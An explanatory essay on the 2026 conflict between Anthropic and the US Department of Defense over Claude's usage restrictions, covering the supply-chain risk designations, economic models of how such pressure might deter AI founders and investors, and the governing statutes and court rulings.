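# The independence of US frontier AI developers from the state, and the effect of government pressure on founders and investors

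## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Most of their customers are civilian, but soldiers and intelligence analysts also use their models, and in early 2026 a disagreement between a developer and the government over how a model could be used became an open conflict. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The government then told all its agencies to stop using Claude, announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

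Critics predicted that the punishment would deter people from founding and funding AI companies. Defenders replied that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Whether the pressure deterred founders and investors is a separate question from when a frontier developer can refuse the state, and the two may have different answers. Anthropic might come through its refusal unharmed while others decide never to risk one, or it might suffer badly without this deterring investors.

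Here, state alignment means the degree to which a developer's terms, products and research follow the government's stated security aims. Independence means a developer's ability to refuse a government demand without losing business unrelated to what it refused. A developer that rejects a contract term is still independent if it loses only that contract, but not if it also loses its civilian customers. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear the government will treat them as it treated someone else. Evidence of a chilling effect therefore has to come from the behavior of other people, not from Anthropic's own losses, however large.

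### What the military bought

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, trained on enormous quantities of text. It can answer questions, summarize documents and write code, and with access to other software it can carry out tasks, sometimes with little supervision. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts about Claude's military use. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and other contractors built Claude into the products they sold the government. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that, until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI system that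 could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

A usage restriction is a contract term in which the developer forbids certain uses of its model. For civilian customers, Anthropic combines these restrictions, set out in a usage policy, with two other protections. It trains Claude to behave in certain ways and runs live safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity. On Claude Gov, the live safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy and relied on the customer's promise to follow it. Once Anthropic delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested before it was used in operations.

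Anthropic does control the model before delivery. Three judges gave weight to this in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), noting that the Pentagon depends on the company for regular updates and that Claude has built-in safeguards against uses Anthropic considers harmful. So the Pentagon's fear of a supplier with its own views about war had some basis in principle, although the idea that Anthropic could step in to stop a live operation does not fit how the military ran Claude.

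By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its civilian one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

### From partnership to ultimatum

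For more than a year, the record shows no objection to these terms from anyone in the Pentagon. While the terms were in force, the department's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), one party's account, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic from September to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and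 draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

While they were talking, the demand became general policy. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave his officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but any concession to the company would now be an exception to a rule for the whole industry. Hegseth also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and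 ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aimed to remove.

The two sides were closer than their later language suggests. In his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons only because current models are too unreliable to run them, and wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to improve the models. He objected more fundamentally to surveillance. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life at massive scale. Amodei argued that much of this is legal only because the law has not caught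 up.

The "any lawful use" clause affects Anthropic only where a use is lawful but the company still won't support it. The Pentagon argued that elected government sets the limit in those cases. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a March 5 statement in which Pentagon spokesmen said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. Amodei replied that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

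Two incidents added to the Pentagon's suspicion, and the accounts of both conflict. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations; Anthropic denies ever asking for one. Both descriptions may be honest, because Anthropic could have seen its offer to grant exceptions by phone as flexible, while military officials could have heard a requirement to call a company in the middle of a battle.

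The other incident followed a raid in which the armed forces had used Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir, a defense software company, took an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval and passed it on to the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any punishment, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid.

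On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that he had other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier formally found to endanger government systems, and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve national defense needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

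Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the threats worked together as bargaining moves, because one gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing and the other threatened to make refusal impossible. On February 26 he answered that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". He also offered to help the military move to another supplier, and the company said it was not walking away from the negotiations, as O'Brien (2026) reported the next morning.

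### Three government acts

What the government did next is easy to treat as one ban. It was three separate acts of very different reach.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out.

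At about the time the deadline expired, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added his own order that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this secondary boycott covered even a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude for its payroll. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking veto power over military operations, but required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified military systems.

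The formal designations came last, under two statutes, in letters dated March 3 that Anthropic received on March 4. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the Pentagon's information technology purchases more broadly. Quartz noted that no American company had received such a designation before.

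| Act | Who had to comply | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, February 27 | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, after a phase-out |
| Secondary boycott, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, including civilian work |
| Section 3252 designation, dated March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in procurements for national security systems |
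| Section 4713 designation, dated March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in all Pentagon procurements the statute covers |

On March 2, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told their clients in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither post cited any legal authority. They thought the boycott went beyond Section 3252 but warned that the Pentagon could enforce it informally. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) took the same view of the statute and assured contractors that they could keep using Claude for everything except Pentagon work. The letters confirmed this, and in April the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had not prohibited contractors from using Claude in work for other clients. But from February 27 to March 4 contractors had only Hegseth's post to go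 by, and a careful contractor would not have risked its military business on a reading of the statute.

The designations also came during a negotiation that seemed to be going well. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The designation letters came later that day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Hegseth notified Congress that the company's restrictions on use created national security risks and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, as Tiron reported. Also on March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition, apologized for the tone of a leaked message to his staff, and said that Anthropic would go to court. The California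 court later ruled the Section 3252 designation unlawful. The appeals court upheld the one under Section 4713, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The three acts affected Anthropic's independence to different degrees. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, which Anthropic never disputed its right to do, that independence would have remained intact. The president's order went further. Within days the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator were ending their use of Claude, though neither had any evident connection with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The boycott went furthest because it applied to sales between private companies.

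The punishment is also hard to explain as a response to a general lack of alignment with the state. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. By its own account it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it lobbied for export controls on chips. It supported the government's security aims in almost every area but refused to go along on two points.

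### How much money was at stake

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was small relative to its business. It was capped at $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion in late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026). The contract was therefore worth at most about 0.7 percent of revenue a year, and contracting records show that the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025. The State Department's first deal for Claude was worth $19,000, and a government-wide agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had a fee of $1. These figures probably miss some income, because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner platforms and the records may not include what the partners passed on.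 That income would have to be very large to make the military an important customer for a company then valued at $380 billion.

The boycott threatened far larger sums. Amazon and Google each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg Government that Hegseth's order as written would stop Anthropic from working with partners such as Amazon. He called that "a death blow". Anthropic told the California court that the designation and the restrictions around it, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is a litigant's estimate of its own injury, and it covers the wider restrictions as well as the designation. Amodei's assurance on March 5 that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected referred only to the letter under Section 3252. Even $2 billion, the least that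 "multiple billions" could mean, would be twenty times the most that the Pentagon agreement could have brought in over a year.

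## Why government pressure might deter founders and investors

A threat as large as the boycott matters to people outside Anthropic only if they expect to face one themselves. Economists have studied such expectations for decades, mostly for factories, mines and foreign companies in poor countries, and some of their reasoning also applies to frontier AI.

### The hold-up problem

A developer has to spend heavily on training a model before any customer pays for it. If the venture fails, the developer can use its chips for other work, but it can't recover what it spent on computing time, electricity and salaries. These sunk costs weaken its bargaining position, because once the money is spent, any price above the cost of running the model is better than no sale. The other party can then demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

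*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and buying it cost the equivalent of $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will do no better by refusing. The publisher has then taken almost $2,000 a day that the owner needed to recover the investment. Owners who expect this will choose less specialized equipment to avoid being "locked in". In a footnote, Klein and colleagues called the relevance to private investment under "opportunistic" governments "painfully obvious".

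By this reasoning, the Pentagon's contract alone gave it little power over Anthropic. The second publisher protects the owner of the press, and Anthropic had many other customers. An ordinary buyer can take only the difference between its own price and the next best offer, but a government can also interfere with that offer. If the first publisher could forbid the second to deal with the owner, the press would be worth only the $1,000 a day it could earn elsewhere, and the sum at risk would grow from $2,000 to $3,000. The secondary boycott threatened Anthropic in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have ended those sales.

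A state is also harder to hold to a bargain than a publisher is. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) models a company investing in a country whose government can break their agreement and seize the output without legal penalty. If they dealt only once, the government would seize everything, so the company would never invest. Repeated dealings make investment possible because a government that seizes this year's output loses next year's investment. Even so, the company invests too little at first and reaches the efficient level later, if at all.

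Thomas and Worrall also list ways for companies to protect themselves, such as continuous innovation and technology that is hard to operate without outside help. Anthropic has some of both protections. The military relies on it for updates, and if the government ruined the company, it would be left with a model that would soon be outdated. The government therefore has a reason for restraint, though a weaker one when rivals can supply the next model. American companies can also sue. *Private Investment and Political Uncertainty*, published in July 2000, discusses checks and balances as a way for governments to limit their own opportunism toward investors. Because of the courts, the expropriation model is too pessimistic for the United States, although a ruling months later may not bring back customers who have left.

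### R Street's argument

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied this kind of reasoning to frontier AI within days of the president's order. Its paper *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* starts from two assumptions behind any long and expensive investment: that the government will honor contracts and will not expropriate assets. Companies that doubt either will adjust how much they invest. They will also spend time and money cultivating politicians and officials to protect their assets and win contracts, which R Street regards as a waste for society.

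The think tank also expects research to suffer. Developers would pay less attention to benefiting consumers or improving their models and more to political "pet projects", and work such as medical applications might lose out. A developer's promises about the use of its models help distinguish it from Chinese competitors in the eyes of allied countries and foreign customers, who have less reason to trust those promises if Washington can force the developer to abandon them.

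Some of these arguments fit the Anthropic case better than others. The government took ownership of nothing, so "expropriation" fairly describes only the secondary boycott, which would have destroyed much of the company's value without transferring it to anyone. The point about contracts is stronger, since the Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for months before it demanded their removal. The claim about research is the most speculative, because R Street names no project that a developer has dropped or taken up. R Street also calls the costs invisible, since they consist of innovations that never occur. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to refute, and testing it means looking at what companies do openly, such as hiring lobbyists or changing their terms.

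Frontier developers are especially vulnerable to changes in investor sentiment because they raise money in repeated rounds. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, warned that a designation would make investors doubt whether Anthropic was worth funding through "the next round of scaling". Investors can't recover money already spent on training, but they can refuse to provide more. If a developer's current model will soon be out of date, it can't wait long for them to reconsider.

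### A worked example

Suppose a developer needs $100 million to train a model, and investors expect the resulting business to be worth V if the government leaves it alone. Let q be the probability that the government designates the company a supply-chain risk, and let L be the share of V that a designation would destroy. The expected value of the business is then V(1 − qL). Investors who care only about average returns will put up the money if this comes to at least $100 million. With V in millions of dollars, the condition is

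qL ≤ 1 − 100/V

| Value without the threat (V) | Expected loss (qL) that makes the investment fail |
|---|---|
| $105 million | above about 4.8% |
| $125 million | above 20% |
| $200 million | above 50% |
| $500 million | above 80% |

If a business needs a $100 million investment and would be worth $200 million, investors can expect at least to break even as long as the chance of total ruin is no more than one half. If it would be worth only $105 million, a one-in-twenty chance of ruin is enough to create an expected loss. The threat therefore first deters marginal ventures, which investors were barely willing to fund. Losing them does less harm than losing the same number of strong companies, though some ventures that look marginal at the start later prove very valuable.

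The result depends heavily on L, and the government's three acts imply very different values for it. If a developer that refused lost only a contract as small as Anthropic's, L would be about 1 percent, and punishment would stop only ventures worth less than about $101 million, even if it were certain. The formal designations imply a somewhat higher L, and the boycott, read literally, implies one close to 100 percent.

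Nervous customers could also push L above what the law requires. Usama Fayyad, quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, expected many businesses to hesitate before dealing with a company that carried such a "scarlet letter". But *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) quoted an investor who expected the dispute to be a "net positive" because of the public support it had won Anthropic, which would make L negative. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies include such warnings in a prospectus out of legal caution, so this one doesn't help much in estimating L.

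Research on foreign investment supports the idea that total losses deter investors far more than partial ones. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) compared 83 developing economies over several decades. A one-standard-deviation reduction in expropriation risk was associated with 72 percent more foreign direct investment. Most other measures of a country's institutions had no significant effect after controlling for contract enforcement. By analogy, an enforced boycott would deter investors much more than a lost contract. The analogy is loose because a foreign manufacturer can usually build its factory in another country, while investors in frontier AI have few good alternatives to American companies. Earlier studies also disagreed about whether expropriation risk affects foreign investment at all.

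Before 2026, investors had little reason to think q was above zero for an American company. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would signal to "numerous other companies" what the government was willing to do. The court ruling that upheld the Section 4713 designation in September may have raised q again. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, called the decision troubling and said that it increased contractors' uncertainty. But q varies by company, and it is lower for one that never refuses the Pentagon to the extent that investors associate designation with refusal.

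The worked example includes the threat only once, but an investor faces it every year. *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik 1989) models businesses deciding whether to move capital in response to a reform that the government might later reverse. The extra annual return they require is the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the sunk costs of entering and leaving. If those costs are 75 percent of the capital and the yearly chance of reversal is 10 percent, it takes a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points to restore the incentive to invest. The model assumes that investors are indifferent to risk, so the effect doesn't depend on risk aversion. In the worked example, a 2 percent chance of designation each year would add up to almost 10 percent over five years. If designation meant ruin, that would be about twice the risk the $105 million business could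 bear.

The effect of government pressure also depends on how long it lasts. In a growth model with irreversible investment, Aizenman and Marion found that policy uncertainty affects long-run growth only if the policies persist. If investors see the Anthropic affair as a quarrel between particular people, its influence on other companies should fade. But Hegseth's January memorandum applies to every AI supplier, which gives investors a reason to expect more lasting pressure.

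### Why compliance is likelier than exit

Instead of staying away, the developer can invest and avoid the danger by dropping its usage restriction. Let R be the restriction's dollar value to the developer. R includes the business of customers who trust the company more because of the restriction, the work of employees who would otherwise leave, and whatever the founders would pay to keep to their convictions. Keeping the restriction has an expected cost of qLV, so the developer complies if R is less than qLV. When V is $200 million and qL is 5 percent, it complies if R is less than $10 million. The same threat is far too small to stop the investment, which would take a qL of more than 50 percent.

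Complying can also keep a venture viable when the threat would otherwise make the developer abandon it. The developer gives up only if the business is worth less than $100 million whether or not it accepts the restriction, which requires both qLV and R to exceed V − 100. Each would have to be above $100 million for the $200 million business, and above $5 million for the $105 million business. The model therefore predicts compliance much more readily than exit.

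At Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion, a qL of 5 percent would put the expected cost of refusing at $19 billion. The most valuable developers have the most to lose by resisting pressure, although they are the least likely to disappear under it. Anthropic's refusal suggests that its leaders valued the two restrictions very highly or thought qL was much smaller than 5 percent. They may also have expected goodwill from the refusal to offset some of the loss.

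Founders and investors may disagree about R. Someone who cares only about returns will count the customers and employees but not the founders' convictions. For people who start a company to build AI within certain limits, R may be higher than any plausible qLV. According to Mathews, Anthropic's founders were such people, having left OpenAI in 2021 to develop systems that were both powerful and safe. Pressure on developers could therefore change who founds frontier companies without much changing the number of companies.

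A developer can also keep its restriction and stop selling to the military. If government sales account for 1 percent of the $200 million business, leaving that market costs $2 million, far less than the $10 million expected cost of staying and refusing. This option is safe only if the government leaves the company alone afterwards, and the Pentagon's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act suggests it might not.

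Compliance does not remove every danger. In June 2026 the government used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models, which has no obvious connection to military contract terms. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who expected customers to worry that the government could cut off future models from OpenAI and Google too. If dropping the restriction only halved qL, the $200 million business should give up no more than $5 million for that reduction. Developers might also wait, which the model leaves out. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, predicted that unexplained use of these powers would make companies "slow-walk new models".

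### Reasons to expect less deterrence

The government is also an attractive customer. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $5.9 trillion in federal contracts to publicly traded American companies. They found that an extra $10 million in research and development contracts led companies to spend $4.7 million more of their own money on research and development. They argue that companies do this because the winner of a research contract can often expect a much larger production contract without competition. In 2021, for example, the space company Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion in costs for a chance to stay in NASA's competition for a lunar lander. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* estimates that winning the average research contract is worth 19 times the contract's maximum revenue, although only 7.5 percent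 of companies ever received a contract in the most valuable quarter.

These figures describe established companies between the 1980s and 2015. *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), the later version of the study, found that the effect was concentrated in large, vertically integrated companies and had weakened over time. Military demand may therefore draw existing developers further into defense work without encouraging anyone to start a new company. It also gives developers more reason to comply with the government, because those hoping for large contracts later have more to lose by refusing now.

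An exclusion also benefits rival developers, as OpenAI's classified deal showed, and a contractor that gives up Claude still needs a model from someone. An investor with shares in several developers may lose on one and gain on another. Anthropic's risk is widely spread, since Axios counted more than 200 investors who had together put in over $60 billion. Holding many companies reduces the effect of bad luck at any one of them, but it doesn't remove an average loss that affects them all. Founders usually can't spread their risk this way, because most of their wealth and years of their work are in one company. For the same q and L, the threat should therefore deter founders more than large funds.

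Some investors may have allowed for political risk long ago. According to Axios, venture capitalists used to avoid technology startups that worked closely with government, except in biotechnology, because they considered politics and procurement too volatile. Many had dropped this caution in recent years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, from April 2026, argues that the state has brought every technology that alters its power under its authority in national security applications. If investors already believed that, they learned little from the punishment of Anthropic. The theory of hold-up doesn't always predict too little investment either. In *Expropriation and Control Rights*, Schnitzer studied "creeping expropriation", in which the host country gradually takes more from a company. She showed that the company may invest too little if its alternatives are weak but too much if they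 are very strong, and a frontier developer with a large civilian business has strong alternatives.

Finally, the buyer can be the victim of hold-up. In Klein and colleagues' printing example, the press owner can also exploit the publisher, who may have no other press available when the next edition is due. The Pentagon feared something similar from an AI supplier. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, it reasoned that if every contractor could veto particular uses, corporate boards would shape military doctrine through a "patchwork of private restrictions". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) likewise complained that the government had come to depend on AI systems whose rules could change after the fact. A buyer with such worries may pay more for a model without restrictions, in which case developers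 would drop theirs even if nobody threatened them.

This danger justifies looking for a second supplier, or settling the permitted uses before signing a contract. The Pentagon could also stop buying from Anthropic, and Klein and colleagues treat the loss of future business as a normal way to keep trading partners honest. But the danger doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to interfere with Anthropic's sales to other companies, since those sales didn't affect whether the armed forces could rely on Claude.

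### What to look for

A general fall in "innovation" would be very hard to detect, so it helps to take each kind of decision separately.

Government pressure should reduce the number of new frontier developers only slightly, if at all, and any losses should be among marginal ventures. It is more likely to change the kind of people who become founders, with fewer starting companies built around limits that the government might reject. If new developers steadily appeared that announced such limits and also sold to the government, that would be evidence against this change.

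Investors should pay less for companies that have both usage restrictions and exposure to government than for similar companies without them. Measuring this effect requires comparing what these companies raise with what they would have raised without the punishment of Anthropic. A comparison with the previous year isn't enough, because investment may be rising across the whole industry. Successful fundraising by Anthropic would suggest that L was small in its case, but it would reveal little about L for a weak startup.

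An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) warned of a chilling effect that could damage partnerships across the defense sector. Under the model, the developers most likely to stop selling to the government are those that earn little from it and care a great deal about their restrictions, while companies that hope for large contracts are likely to keep bidding. If both groups left the market at the same rate, the trade-off between revenue and restrictions would not explain their exit.

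Under the model, government pressure should have its largest effect on whether developers keep usage restrictions. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management at Northeastern, predicted that contract terms would become less negotiable and that companies might hesitate to develop ethical guardrails. If the model is right, developers will drop restrictions in military contracts first and keep them for civilian customers who value them. Compliance alone doesn't prove a chilling effect, since a company may simply want the sale. The evidence would be better if a developer gave up a restriction after February 27 and had resisted the same request before. If rivals kept equivalent restrictions and went unpunished, that would be evidence against a chilling effect.

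Axios reported that defense officials resented Amodei's public statement and felt that he should have walked away more quietly. If publicity increases the chance of punishment, companies will argue with the government in private and leave open criticism to trade associations. Silence can have many causes, so the most useful evidence of this effect would be people who say one thing on the record and another anonymously.

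R Street expects developers to spend more on political influence. The increase should be largest at the most valuable companies, which have the most to protect, and it should include companies that have never quarreled with the Pentagon. Total lobbying spending is a poor test of this prediction because developers also lobby about energy, copyright and state laws. Lobbying disclosures that mention procurement or defense would be more informative, especially if they became more common soon after the designation.

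## What the statutes and two court rulings allow

In the worked example, a designation would destroy between about 1 percent and nearly 100 percent of a developer's value. The real figure depends largely on what the law lets officials do to a company that refuses them. They can buy from someone else, debar the company, exclude it under Section 3252 or Section 4713, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Two federal courts have ruled on the two exclusions, and they disagreed on most of the questions they both faced.

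### Buying elsewhere and debarment

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court gave the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers. When Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March, she expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other providers.

The Constitution limits this freedom slightly. Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a public body that drops a contractor over the contractor's public statements must show that its own interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that Supreme Court precedent had already ruled out ending a contract for that purpose.

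Debarment shuts a company out of federal contracts across the government, usually for misconduct such as fraud. The standard rules give the company notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. They also bar contractors from signing a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a debarred company unless they have a compelling reason or are buying an off-the-shelf commercial product. Lin cited this rule when the government argued that its ordinary powers could not keep Anthropic out of subcontracts. The off-the-shelf exception weakens her answer somewhat, because a contractor could claim that it covers the commercial version of Claude. But the Pentagon had not mentioned subcontracts when it justified the designation, and its files contained no explanation of why the ordinary rules would fail.

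### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 because it was concerned that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Two years later, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without going through the debarment procedure, but the secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. A Pentagon regulation also requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

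Section 4713 is broader, partly because the head of any agency can use it. On paper, suppliers also get more protection, because they normally receive notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes them. An agency head can postpone both if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any agency |
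| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute in advance | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

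The D.C. Circuit explained that Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and forbid others to use that supplier in their work for the agency. Neither statute applies to a contractor's other business. The government's lawyers admitted to Lin that no law authorized the secondary boycott, but they asked her to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She refused, partly because the Pentagon could still have enforced his order informally.

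### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's alternative threat was to take Claude under the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president make a company accept defense orders and fill them ahead of its other work, if he finds the company capable of doing so. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Willful refusal to comply is a crime. The government could probably have used these powers to put its order for Claude ahead of civilian orders, but lawyers can dispute whether it could have demanded Claude without the usage restrictions.

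The Pentagon could argue that it wanted the same product under a different contract. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so removing them would have required no engineering, and the president's power to set conditions is broad. Anthropic could answer that the act governs the order in which a company serves its customers, not what it sells. The Commerce Department's rules under the act generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The two restrictions had been part of Anthropic's terms for the military from the start. But the department can override that right, and Anthropic would then have to argue about the reach of the act itself.

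The government would have a weaker legal basis for demanding a retrained model. If Claude refused a military task because of its training, Anthropic would have to build a model it had never sold, which looks much less like filling an order. Hegseth chose the designations instead, so neither court had to decide these questions, and the government can still make the same threat against other developers.

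### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained that it had to use both because only the D.C. Circuit can review some designations, and that court generally cannot be the first to hear other federal claims because it is an appeals court. The California case covered the president's order, the secondary boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The Washington case concerned Section 4713.

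The two courts' early rulings differed. On March 26 Lin suspended all the measures before her. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation, although it found Anthropic's questions "novel and difficult" (text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that the principles in the California case affect every federal contractor whose opinions the government dislikes.

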